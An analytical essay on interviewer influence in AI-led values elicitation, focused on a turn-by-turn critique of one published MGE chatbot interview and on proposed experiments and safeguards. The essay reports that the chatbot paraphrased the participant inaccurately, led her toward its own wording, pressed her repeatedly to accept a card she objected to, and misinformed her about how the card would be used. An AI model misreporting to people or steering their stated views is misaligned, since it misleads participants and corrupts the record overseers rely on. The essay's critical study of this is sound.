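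For the learning to be fair, participants should also read the best case for keeping the first value, preferably from someone who lives by it, and be told what is lost by moving to the second. The story should fit the situation in question, so the mother should read about a child and his homework, not an adult's hobby. She should know that a model invented the narrator, and be able to answer that a parent needs both values. Her vote should also depend on how good the reasons are, so a weak story about the same move should get fewer votes than a strong one. A graph made this way would probably have more gaps and more contested edges. But if the mother still voted for curiosity after reading about a boy who failed a year because nobody made him do his sums, her vote would be much better evidence about the two values.

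## One published interview examined turn by turn

Klingefjord and colleagues print one MGE interview in full, without the participant's name. She is a Christian who opposes abortion, and she chose the scenario in which a Christian girl asks ChatGPT whether to have an abortion. In her first message she wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, and that an abortion would be murder. A language model rated this the most ideological of all the first replies to that question. By the end of the interview she had a values card titled "Religious Adherence".

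The researchers regard this interview as a success. They say the process gathered her constitutive attentional policies, and that the resulting value was "a substantial reduction in ideology". The whole conversation is published, so readers can check which parts of the card came from her.

### The chatbot's eleven messages

The chatbot wrote eleven messages and the participant ten. The table labels the chatbot's messages as open questions, leading questions, paraphrases that add content, suggested wording, or pressure to accept. Pressure to accept means that the chatbot defended the card against an objection and then asked again. Several messages have two labels because the chatbot usually restated the participant's last answer before asking the next question.

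| Turn | What the chatbot did | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply to the girl | Open question |
| 2 | Credited her with "aligning actions according to religious teachings", then asked for a personal story | Paraphrase that adds content; open question |
| 3 | Asked for a difficult decision "where your faith guided you" | Leading question |
| 4 | Told her she had been "torn between your personal situation and your faith", then asked what stood out | Paraphrase that adds content; open question |
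| 5 | Credited her with valuing "maturation and reflection", then asked what she attended to in such moments | Paraphrase that adds content; open question |
| 6 | Told her that she reflects on "the full outcomes of your actions", then asked whether this opens up new possibilities and helps her find the right path | Paraphrase that adds content; leading question |
| 7 | Added that she consults "religious texts", then asked whether this makes her more confident and more aligned with her values | Paraphrase that adds content; leading question |
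| 8 | Showed her the card, then asked whether it was accurate and what she would change | Suggested wording |
| 9 | Answered her objection and asked if she was satisfied with the card "as it is" | Pressure to accept |
| 10 | Answered her second objection and asked about a narrower use of the card | Pressure to accept |
| 11 | Thanked her for submitting her value | None of these |

Some of these labels are debatable. Turn 3 presupposes that her faith had guided a difficult decision, but that was a small assumption because she had just quoted a commandment, and she still described a decision that her faith had not guided.

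The chatbot thanked her for her opening declaration about murder as readily as for her later remarks about her feelings, so its thanks gave her little idea of what kind of answer was expected. Its requests for a personal story were a clearer cue. She answered the first by arguing that God never exempted babies from "Thou shalt not kill", and the chatbot asked again for a story.

### From her story to the chatbot's version of it

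Her story was about a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She wrote that she was already a Christian but would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. The chatbot replied that she had been torn between her situation and her faith. She had described selfishness and said nothing about being torn. The chatbot's version makes her look better, because a person who struggles with her conscience seems more admirable than one who doesn't.

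When the chatbot asked what stood out about that time, she said that she had since matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. The chatbot took this to mean that she values the process of maturation and reflection, and how it can change a person's perspective. But she was pleased with the beliefs she had reached. If she valued changes of perspective in themselves, she would also have to admire a Christian who reflected for years and became pro-choice, and nothing she wrote suggests she would.

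The paraphrase in turn 6 is the least accurate. She had written, with regret, that she "did not fully consider the full outcome" of her actions, but the chatbot told her that she reflects on the full outcomes when she makes decisions. It also turned her memory of having been scared and worried into a general practice of attending to fear and worry. She may have meant that she now thinks ahead. People who regret not doing so usually try to later, and her message could be read as partly about how she thinks now. But the chatbot didn't ask. It repeated the claim in turn 7, and she didn't correct it either time.

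The questions also became more leading as the interview went on, and turns 6 and 7 contain four that invite a yes. She answered the first pair in the chatbot's phrases, "new possibilities" and "the right path", but added the condition that she must remember to look to the Bible. She answered the second pair with a plain yes and repeated both of its phrases, saying that consulting the Bible makes her more confident in her decisions and more aligned in her values. The researchers learn almost nothing from this answer, since few believers would say that reading the Bible makes them less confident. But the exchange probably did little harm, because confidence doesn't appear on the card.

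The chatbot may have asked these four questions to check that her attentional policies were constitutive. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech* claims that the chatbot double-checks that it is "not incepting values in people's minds, or finding a value that just sounds good". Nothing else in this interview before the card looks like such a check, and a participant could easily have said yes to all four questions even if the value only sounded good.

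*Values Elicitation Technique*, a guide for teams of human interviewers that also works with attentional policies, includes a better check, which is to ask whether the value was the source of meaning in the person's story. Religious adherence can't have guided the choice in this participant's story, because she was ready to act against what she now believes. But it might explain why the memory matters to her today, and a human interviewer could have asked about that.

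Her story also weakens the argument that cards are hard to fake because people learn what a value directs their attention to by acting on it. She probably acts on her faith often, and she wrote that reading the Bible keeps her on the right path. But in the only decision she described in any detail, she hadn't acted on her faith.

### The words on the card

The card's summary is that ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. The card then lists four things to attend to: times when faith shapes a decision, feelings of "loyalty and blessing" that come from keeping to religious principles, actions that "align" with the user's faith, and the consequences of not adhering to it.

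Neither she nor the chatbot had mentioned loyalty or blessing before the card appeared. The chatbot introduced the word "align" and used it in three messages before she repeated it once. Klingefjord and colleagues said in a talk about their paper that listeners could ignore a card's title and description, which are generated, because the attentional policies are the important part. Here, the invented phrase is one of those policies.

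The card also leaves out most of what she said she pays attention to. She wrote that she thinks of how others would feel instead of focusing only on herself. This is the clearest attentional policy in the interview, and the chatbot repeated it to her twice, but it isn't on the card. Her fear, her worry and the Bible are missing too. The last item may reflect her remark about outcomes, but it concerns the consequences of disobeying a religion, while she was writing about the outcome of her own actions.

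A card made from her own words might have had ChatGPT consider how scared the girl is, whether she has thought about others' feelings and the full outcome, and what the Bible says. That card would be much more useful to someone advising a frightened student.

It would also have served one of the paper's aims. Klingefjord and colleagues treat women who have considered an abortion as experts on this scenario, and they want the process to bring such people's values to the top. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. These conversations produced 20 different values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the 60. This participant was probably among them, since she wrote that she would have had an abortion. Yet a believer who had never been in her position could have supplied almost everything on her card.

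The transcript doesn't show whether the model wrote this card for her or the matching step took it from an earlier interview. If the model wrote it, the model added loyalty and blessing and left out the feelings of others. If it came from an earlier interview, "loyalty and blessing" may be another believer's own words. In that case, the card the model first drafted for her, which she never saw, may have kept more of what she said.

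### "Only with fellow Christians"

When the chatbot asked whether the card was accurate, she replied, "Yes exactly. As long as the person is a Christian." She said that Jesus is the only way to the Father, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to adhere to their faith would violate hers.

She had read the card correctly. The chatbot had said it was about respecting "your religious beliefs", but its text concerns "the user", which means anyone who talks to ChatGPT. The mistake began in turn 2, when she wrote about Jesus and God and the chatbot called this "religious teachings". Later it called the Bible "religious texts". The broader words made little difference while the conversation was about her own life, but they mattered once they were part of a card that could apply to people of any religion.

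This broadening may have been deliberate. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which described the process before the trial, explains that a language model writes the text of the cards and that this text makes it easier for people with different ideologies to embrace the same card. A Muslim could accept "Religious Adherence", for example. The institute sees this as an advantage, but she objected to it.

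The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her personal values and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". This is hard to reconcile with the project's purpose. In its first report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute says it wants to make one model that works for Republicans, Democrats and people across cultures. The chatbot had also begun by asking how ChatGPT should respond to the girl's question and others like it.

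The reply was arguably true in a narrow sense, since each value in the moral graph applies only in certain contexts, and a card that other participants judge less wise may never guide a model. That defence doesn't cover the chatbot's next message, which told her that the process was about how her values might guide ChatGPT's interactions "with you specifically". The paper mentions separate personalised models only as one possible response to conflicts that the graph can't resolve. Nothing in it suggests that the institute wanted the chatbot to tell people this, and GPT-4 may have made it up to reassure her. The chatbot then asked her to approve a card after misinforming her about how the project would use it.

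In the first of these replies, the chatbot also promised that ChatGPT would respect the beliefs of users with other religions, which was what she had objected to. She refused the card, saying that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false god. The chatbot then asked whether the card was accurate if they focused only on her own interactions with ChatGPT. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript ends without a revised card.

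Adding one word would have met her objection: "ChatGPT should help the Christian user adhere to their religious beliefs." When the chatbot first showed her the card, it asked for changes, and she gave one. In its next two messages, it asked only whether she would accept the card. MGE is supposed to let participants edit a card until they are satisfied, but she asked for the same change three times and never got it.

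The missing condition makes no difference for the girl in the scenario, because she is a Christian, but it matters once the card guides ChatGPT in other situations, as the researchers hope cards will.

The institute might have a good reason to leave the condition out. A public consultation about a model that people of every religion will use could reasonably refuse to record that only Christians deserve help with their faith. The Meaning Alignment Institute openly says that its interviews look beneath "bad values", such as white supremacy, for a motivation that others can relate to. But it adds that the person must agree that the chatbot has captured their underlying value, and must endorse that value on reflection. The interviewee agreed only on a condition that the card doesn't contain. The institute could have recorded her objection beside the card, or told her that the project couldn't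 accept her condition and let her withdraw.

### How well the interview reached her underlying value

Much of the transcript supports the researchers. The chatbot had asked only for a difficult decision, and she chose to tell the story about college, which is personal and unflattering. In turn 6, when the chatbot was talking about feelings and outcomes, she steered the conversation back to the Bible. She also refused the card outright, which none of the Dutch patients in Hak and de Boer's study did with a counsellor's paraphrase, so the chatbot clearly had not worn her down. She objected only to whom the card covered, so she may have been content with "loyalty and blessing", a natural enough way for a believer to describe her faith.

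The chatbot didn't invent the value either, since the participant brought up faith in nearly every message. But this makes it doubtful that the interview uncovered anything *underlying*. Her first message began by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and the card is a broader version of that sentence. It sounds less ideological mainly because it leaves out Jesus and her verdict on abortion. If the girl belonged to a church that accepts abortion in cases like hers, a model that followed the card would help her act on that belief, and the participant would call the abortion murder.

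Klingefjord and colleagues add that her value fell in a part of the graph about religion, where "Faith-anchored personal growth" won. They cite this as an example of how winning values reduce ideology further, but they don't report what she thought of the winner. The winning value stresses personal conscience, whereas she had written that the Bible says what to do in just about any circumstance, so she might not consider it wiser. It is closer to the chatbot's phrase about maturation and reflection than to anything she said. That could be a coincidence, but it fits the suspicion that the model favours growth and autonomy over obedience.

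### Influence without evidence of confabulation

The interview shows that the chatbot influenced what the project recorded. At least one attentional policy on the card contains ideas that the interviewee had not expressed, and the card lacks a condition that she stated three times. The interview doesn't show how large the influence was overall, because nobody knows what would have been on her card with a different interviewer.

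There is no sign that she confabulated. Her views about abortion and other religions seem to have been the same at the end as at the beginning. She approved of "loyalty and blessing" without saying more, and both feelings may have been part of her faith for years. Evidence from before the interview might show whether they were, but the conversation can't. The project seems to have changed its record of her values, but not the values themselves.

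Before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute warned that the chatbot could "lead the witness", leaving people with cards that don't represent their true position, or even with false values that serve whoever runs the system. It said it would collect data on this and other pitfalls in the coming trials, but the paper's list of limitations doesn't mention the problem. This participant's card is an example of the milder outcome, since it represents her position only in part.

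One interview can't show how often this happened, and the researchers printed this one as an example because its opening message was so ideological. It may be unusually bad, since her belief that other religions are false conflicts with a card that anyone could share, whereas a parent who cares about curiosity would have no such conflict. It may also be unusually easy to diagnose, because a less determined person might have accepted the card the first time the chatbot defended it, and her transcript would look like an ordinary success.

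A reader commenting on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the post that announced the work on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the researchers had collected data on what happens when they change the process in sensible ways. The paper reports no test of different instructions for the interviewer.

More transcripts would help even without such a test. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes its open data as an export of the moral graph, plus data about participants, their experience and their contributions. This description doesn't mention complete conversations. The institute also says an outside group could audit how the chatbot turns chats into values. That group would need to read the other 480 or so interviews.

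## Measuring and reducing the interviewer's influence

To measure an interviewer's influence on someone, researchers would need to know what that person would have said to a different interviewer. A person can have a first interview only once, so researchers have to compare groups. If they assign people at random to two chatbots that differ only in their instructions, the groups should be alike on average before the interviews. A difference afterwards that is too large to be chance must come from the chatbots.

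### Two interviewers and one value

Suppose 200 parents discuss the ten-year-old who won't do his homework. Researchers randomly assign 100 of them to a probing chatbot, which asks for the good thing behind every rule, and 100 to a plain chatbot, which asks only for reasons and examples. The same model writes all the cards. Judges who don't know which chatbot each parent talked to then check each parent's cards for one about curiosity. In this invented example, they find one for 40% of the parents who talked to the probing chatbot and 22% of those who talked to the plain one.

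The difference is 18 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary between repetitions with new parents, is:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 100) ≈ 0.064

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 31 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result shows interviewer influence, meaning only that the instructions changed what the project recorded.

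The result doesn't show that anyone confabulated. The extra parents with curiosity cards could be like Maya, who only needed help with the words, in which case the plain chatbot got them wrong. They could also be like Tom, who backdated a new value, or Joan, who wanted to finish. Some may have formed the value on the spot and said so. All these parents count equally toward the 40%, so we can't tell from that figure which chatbot was more faithful.

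It also can't show how many parents the choice of chatbot affected. Some might have received a curiosity card only from the probing chatbot and others only from the plain one, and these effects would partly cancel out. The table shows the two extremes that fit the same totals.

| Would receive a curiosity card from | Fewest parents affected | Most parents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Both chatbots | 22% | 0% |
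| Only the probing chatbot | 18% | 40% |
| Only the plain chatbot | 0% | 22% |
| Neither | 60% | 38% |

An 18-point difference could therefore mean that the choice of chatbot decided the matter for 18% of parents or for as many as 62%.

An experiment like this would need some changes to MGE. The researchers should switch off the step that shows people cards from earlier interviews, because one early card could otherwise spread through a whole group and make the interval narrower than it should be. They should also choose in advance which value to compare. If they compared all 85 values from the 2023 graph at the usual 5% threshold, about four would seem to differ even if the chatbots had no influence. To have a good chance of detecting a difference as subtle as 25% versus 20%, they would need roughly 1,100 people per chatbot, more than twice as many as in the whole 2023 trial.

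Dropout can also bias the comparison. In a 2026 study of interviews about migration, Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to speak to a chatbot, type to it or choose between the two. Only 571 remained in the analysis. The researchers couldn't link the records of many participants, and others dropped out, mostly in the group that had to speak. If a probing chatbot drove away people who dislike personal questions, those who stayed would no longer be comparable with the plain chatbot's group.

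### Experiments with random assignment so far

No published experiment seems to have made this comparison for interviews that produce values cards. The nearest is *Automated Interviewer or Augmented Survey?* (Cuevas, Brown and colleagues, 2023), in which 399 employees of a large technology company used a survey to rate how important seven values are for AI systems. They then discussed three of those values with one of three chatbots, assigned at random. The first chatbot asked follow-up questions that the researchers had written in advance. The second used a language model to write follow-ups based on the answers. The third did the same, then summarised the conversation and asked whether the summary was right.

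Cuevas and colleagues found no significant difference between the three groups in how much people wrote. People rated their experience at 5.2 on an 11-point scale with the prewritten questions, and at 6.7 and 7.1 with the two chatbots that used a model. The researchers did not compare what people in each group said mattered to them, although they had everyone's ratings of their values from before the chat. Judges who don't know which chatbot asked the questions could still read the conversations and estimate how each person would rate the same values afterwards. If the estimates differed more from the original ratings in one group than in the others, that would be evidence that the chatbot influenced the values people stated.

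*AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of an open-source interviewing platform with 40 university students. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a trained human interviewer or the chatbot, and both interviewed in writing about how students seek academic help. The chatbot asked significantly more questions and collected more text per interview. Answers to the human interviewers were 38% longer per question, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). Both sets of answers scored 4.9 out of 5 for relevance. Answers to the human interviewers scored slightly higher for specificity (3.8 against 3.5), but this difference was not significant either.

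These measures show whether a chatbot can collect usable answers, but not whether it changes them. The pilot was also too small to measure influence. With 20 people per interviewer, the 18-point difference in the invented example would have an interval from about −10 to 46 points. But the same platform can randomly assign people to differently worded versions of an interview, so a larger study would need little new software.

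Wuttke and colleagues also randomly varied the chatbot's instructions, using either a short prompt of about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) or a fuller one of about 3,000. They don't report the comparison in the 2026 paper, although researchers need this kind of evidence to study interviewer influence.

### Interviewing the same people again

A second interview some weeks later can show whether a recorded value lasts. Even the same chatbot may record a different value for a person just because of a new mood or a different opening remark. Researchers should therefore interview some people twice with the same chatbot to measure how often this happens. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a change between two different chatbots is due to the chatbots.

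The most informative comparison is between people whose first interviews differed but whose second interviews were the same. Suppose all 200 parents talk to the plain chatbot six weeks later. If 22% of each group now get a curiosity card, the probing chatbot had no lasting effect on the totals. If the parents who first talked to the probing chatbot still get more curiosity cards, its effect lasted. Persuasion research gives some reason to expect the effect to fade, since the change Hackenburg and colleagues measured in people's policy views had mostly disappeared within months.

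A lasting difference could still mean that parents have started to live by the value, become used to telling a false story about their past, or just remembered the card. A lack of change does not prove that the card was right the first time either, because a chatbot that leads people the same way in both interviews would get stable results.

Researchers who study chatbot interviews rarely interview the same person twice. The closest case comes from work that uses interviews to simulate particular people. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) describes a study by Park and colleagues in which a model simulated 1,052 people based on two-hour AI-led interviews. Park's team judged the simulations against how consistently the participants repeated their own survey answers. This standard is sensible because no record of someone's views can be expected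 to match her answers better than she does. But the participants repeated the survey questions, not the interview, so the study provides little evidence about whether a second interviewer would have drawn out the same values.

Su and colleagues' own data suggest that such consistency may be low for difficult choices. Their 46 participants each answered five pairs of questions, with each pair posing the same conflict, such as privacy against usefulness, in two different forms. Participants took the same side both times in only 32.6% of pairs, compared with about 29% expected from random answers under the paper's scoring rules. Some pairs may not have been equivalent, since a person can want equal shares in one situation and rewards for effort in another. But if people change sides this easily within one sitting, a different card six weeks later is weak evidence that either interview misrepresented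 them.

### Planting wrong cards and reversing stories

Researchers can test how often people approve wrong cards. After the interview, they can show a random half of participants the card written for them and the other half a card with a deliberate error.

Nobody has an independent record of a person's values, so an error planted in a values card should depart from what the person wrote. For example, if a mother wrote that she takes the computer away when her son has lied about his homework, one card could leave out the lying, another could add that she wants to teach him that trust is precious, and a third could be about religious faith, which she never mentioned. If nearly everyone rejected the card about faith but few noticed the missing lie, researchers would know that asking people to approve their cards catches only gross errors. A high rejection rate would show that people read their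 cards and are willing to object, but not that they can spot a suggestion they accepted earlier in the interview, because by then it may feel like their own.

Researchers would have to tell everyone about the planted errors afterwards, replace the wrong cards and keep them out of the moral graph.

In a study by Cuevas and colleagues, only seven of the 122 people (5.7%) who saw a summary of their conversation disagreed with it. The researchers call this a promising way to validate results. It may be, but the study could have tested how much people's agreement depended on the summary's accuracy by showing some of them a summary of a colleague's conversation instead.

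MGE's stories need a similar control, because participants judged them in only one direction. A random half of participants could read about someone who moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half about someone who moves from curiosity to discipline. If 80% say the first person became wiser and 20% say the second did, readers evidently favour curiosity whichever way the story runs. If the figures are 80% and 75%, most readers are favouring whichever value the story ends with.

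Even a large gap would leave two explanations open. The model may write better stories about curiosity than about discipline, so researchers should use several stories in each direction and have other people rate how well they are written. Readers may also approve both moves for good reason rather than out of gullibility, since a rigid person may need more curiosity and a scattered one more discipline. The problem would then be that the graph has to rank one value above the other.

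### Predicting later choices

If values guide choices, as MGE assumes, a card that faithfully describes a person's values should help predict that person's later choices, at least in the situations it covers. Researchers could test this by giving a judge the card and checking whether the judge predicts those choices better than when given no information, the most common answer, or a card that somebody else approved. The last comparison matters because a card that fits everyone would predict equally well for everyone.

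Su and colleagues came closest to running this test. A language model asked each of their 46 participants ten open questions on topics such as fears, priorities and conflicts between values. It then asked three to five follow-up questions based on their answers and wrote a summary. Participants typed for about an hour, then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas with no correct answer. Another model, GPT-5, tried to predict these 25 answers from different parts of the interview.

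| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |
| Full interview | 40.0% |
| Ten main questions and answers | 39.5% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

The interview added almost nothing. The results are statistically consistent with a small benefit, but they rule out an improvement of more than about three points from the main questions or from adding the follow-ups.

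To find out why, Su and colleagues had a second model look for evidence in the interviews. For 85% of the 453 wrong predictions on multiple-choice questions, it found nothing that distinguished the person's answer from the alternatives. They also ran the model on every interview without giving it the person's answers. It found relevant evidence in 52% of cases, but in those cases the option this evidence favoured matched the person's choice only 35% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the most common answer. People had described themselves in general terms that didn't settle what they would do, and only nine of the 782 cases contained an explicit statement about the kind of situation in question.

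This counts against the idea that a long talk about values reveals how someone will choose. It doesn't test interviewer influence, because an interviewer could record someone's values perfectly and still fail to predict how that person weighs them against each other. MGE might also do better than Su and colleagues' interviewer, which set out to understand the whole person, because MGE starts with a particular scenario, asks about similar choices and looks for things the person pays attention to. Klingefjord and colleagues could add that a moral graph is supposed to collect what people consider wise, which may differ from what they do.

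However, Wuttke and colleagues cite research by Chopra and Haaland in which AI-led interviews predicted individuals' behaviour six months later. How well such interviews predict behaviour may depend on how closely the questions match the later choice.

If a card predicted a person's later choices, it would contain real information about her, but perhaps only because she had begun to act on it. To rule this out, researchers could, for example, ask parents for permission to read messages they sent to teachers before the interview, and have judges use the cards to predict the content of those messages.

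### Safeguards during the interview

The simplest safeguard is to instruct the chatbot not to suggest answers. Wuttke and colleagues told theirs to stay neutral, take no position and let people elaborate without steering them. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,058 chatbot interviews about AI and the economy. They told their chatbot to acknowledge views without judgement and avoid suggesting answers.

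Such instructions probably help. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, a review by Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), reports that they can dramatically change how an AI interviewer behaves and what it asks. But a chatbot can fail to follow them, as Zhang and colleagues' bot did when it kept asking several questions at once. Instructions that work with one model may also fail with another. When Wuttke and colleagues switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in a pre-test, the interviewer lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that interviews became far too long. The researchers went back to GPT-4o.

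Their participants rated the interviewer as impartial, on average. This is mild evidence that it didn't openly push them, but people can only report bias they notice. A participant in Cuevas and colleagues' study felt freer to talk because an AI would be "much more objective" than a human interviewer. Someone who believes this may be less likely to question what the chatbot says about her.

Software can enforce some rules more reliably than a prompt. In *AInterviewer*, the software can show the main questions exactly as the researchers wrote them. A separate step checks whether the participant has refused to answer and, if so, moves the interview on. That would have spared the Christian participant in the published MGE interview from refusing the same card repeatedly. A similar step could check each follow-up question against SparkMe's scale before the participant sees it, and send back any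 that introduced new content.

Using several models could keep one model's habits from affecting everyone. It would also reveal some influence, because people randomly assigned to different models should receive similar cards if the models make no difference. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses this design to study changes in political views, with a control group to show whether merely chatting with an AI would have changed people's views. But models trained in similar ways may share a bias, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they have no influence. Su and colleagues found that in the few cases where GPT-5 misjudged good evidence, it tended to assume people would follow rules, preserve harmony and honour every obligation. They note that other aligned models have similar tendencies.

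Warning people about a chatbot's influence is easy, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people were told, before talking to a chatbot, that it favoured the political party they opposed. They were harder to persuade than people who weren't told this. But warnings had no effect in the writing experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Perhaps people resist a chatbot they see as a political opponent but have no such reason to resist a helpful interviewer.

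### Safeguards on the card

A card built from the participant's own words makes it easier to catch anything the chatbot added. Each line could quote the sentence that supports it, and software could easily reject any quotation that doesn't appear in her messages. Su and colleagues checked the evidence their models cited this way, and in one test 97% of 1,525 quotations appeared word for word in the interviews.

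Matching words isn't enough, however, because people repeat what a chatbot has just said, as the Christian participant did with "aligned". The software should also search the chatbot's earlier messages and flag any phrase the chatbot used first. But this would give people like Maya, who need help with words, cards with few lines or many flags. Flagged lines should therefore be checked more closely, not removed automatically.

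Asking people to choose between two rival drafts would make it harder for them to agree out of politeness, since they couldn't please the chatbot by choosing both. To reduce acquiescence, the study of perceived bias likewise had people choose between two opposing statements. For a value interview, one draft could use only the person's first message and the other the whole conversation. If the person preferred the second, that would suggest that the interview had added something they recognised or liked. It wouldn't show which of the two, and Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that people often prefer the version that sounds better. The drafts should therefore be equally polished and appear in random order, with an option to reject both.

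Asking "What does this card leave out or get wrong?" might also help, because people who want to be cooperative then have to criticise the card. But this question is leading too, because it assumes that the card has a fault. People may invent faults or change an accurate line just to have something to report. Nobody seems to have tested the question on values cards. Researchers could easily do so by planting errors in the cards, then comparing how many errors people find and how many correct lines they spoil with this question and with "Is this accurate?"

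A project should also keep refusals and conditions next to the card, so that "only with fellow Christians" stays visible even if the organisers decide not to act on it. People also need to be able to say that they have nothing deeper to add. In Su and colleagues' study, six people gave an uninformative answer to one of the fixed follow-up questions, usually that they couldn't think of a relevant experience. The researchers reasonably left these answers out of their predictions, but in a value interview such an answer is informative, because it may mean that the value in question has never guided the person.

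Publishing transcripts lets outsiders detect the interviewer's influence, though it doesn't prevent that influence. Outsiders should read each transcript before seeing the card. When Su and colleagues' auditor could see which predictions were right, it found supporting evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions and only 15% of wrong ones. When it couldn't, predictions were hardly more accurate where it found evidence (43.1%) than where it didn't (41.0%). Readers who know that a card is about curiosity could similarly find curiosity in almost any conversation about a child. Conversations about abortion or religion may identify people even without names, so some transcripts should be open only to approved researchers. Su and colleagues publish only the interviews of participants who agreed to publication.

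### The check for "incepted" values

The Meaning Alignment Institute's chatbot is supposed to check that it isn't "incepting values", but the institute doesn't report how often this check rejects a value or how many suggested values get past it. The check also has a basic problem, because the model that may have suggested a value judges whether it did, and it asks the person who may have adopted that value to confirm it. A better check would give a separate model only the participant's messages and ask which values those messages give evidence for.

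The related guide for human interviewers is more demanding. Teams write down the person's own words during the conversation, then put a proposed value through three tests. If the value fails, they must change or discard it.

1. The person really pays attention to this. Interviewers can ask when she learned the value, what she did before, and when something else mattered more.
2. She doesn't hold the value for the sake of one particular benefit. If any single benefit disappeared, she would still want to live this way.
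3. The value explains why the moment she described was meaningful. Interviewers ask whether it would still have been meaningful if her attention had gone elsewhere.

Asking when something else mattered more is especially useful because it prompts the person to describe the value's limits instead of praising it. If the interviewer asks what she did before, Tom might remember that he believed in discipline until that afternoon.

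But all three tests rely on what people say about themselves, so someone who sincerely believes a made-up account could pass them. Some of the guide's questions are also leading, such as "How did it improve things?", which assumes that the value improved things. And the exercise ends as soon as one interviewer thinks she can form a complete value from her notes, which rewards speed. There is no evidence in the guide of how well the tests work, so for now they are good questions to try in an experiment with planted cards.

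### Fixed wording or flexible conversation

A project could try to reduce the risk from follow-up questions by giving everyone the same ones. Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether interviewers should keep to a script, and the best-known evidence favours flexibility. In *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?* (Schober and Conrad, 1997), professional interviewers asked people factual questions about fictional situations, so the researchers could check every answer. Some interviewers had to keep to the script, while others could explain what a question meant. Both approaches produced very accurate answers when the situation clearly fitted the question. When it didn't, people answered much more accurately if the interviewer could clarify, although the interviews took longer.

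Someone who has bought a lamp may not know whether a survey counts it as furniture. The interviewer can tell her, because the survey's writers decided what "furniture" means. In a value interview, the chatbot can likewise explain what it means by "paying attention to" something. But only the mother can decide what she means by wanting her son to "pass". If the chatbot offers an interpretation, it supplies part of her answer, and there is no fictional record to check that interpretation against. Schober and Conrad's result therefore supports having the chatbot explain its questions, but not having it tell people what their values are.

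Research suggests that flexible AI interviewers can draw out more information but may also influence people's answers. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites work in which people left fewer questions unanswered with model-based phone interviewers than with web forms, but the interviewers carried a higher risk of asking leading questions. Tirumala and colleagues cite a study in which more conversational chatbots led people to disclose more about themselves but also to give slightly more socially desirable answers.

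The benefits depend on what the interview is for. Su and colleagues asked 26 of their participants four fixed follow-up questions as well as the flexible ones. Predictions of their decisions were right 39.4% of the time with the fixed questions and 40.2% with the flexible ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But when GPT-5 made two guesses at each person's Myers–Briggs type, one was right for 17 of the 26 people with the flexible questions and for 12 with the fixed ones. With so few people, this only hints that flexible questions bring out something about a person that fixed ones miss.

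Fixed questions aren't neutral either. Wuttke and colleagues point out that a survey's ready-made answer options can suggest ideas to respondents. A badly worded fixed question leads everyone who reads it, but because they all read the same wording, groups are easier to compare and the fault is easier to find.

A project could begin with fixed questions, letting the chatbot only explain them or ask for an example, and store the answers unchanged before starting a freer conversation. The mother's first record would contain the lie, the exam and her weariness with arguing. If curiosity came up only in the freer conversation, the project could record it as something she said after the chatbot had helped, and ask her which of the two records she wants an AI to follow.
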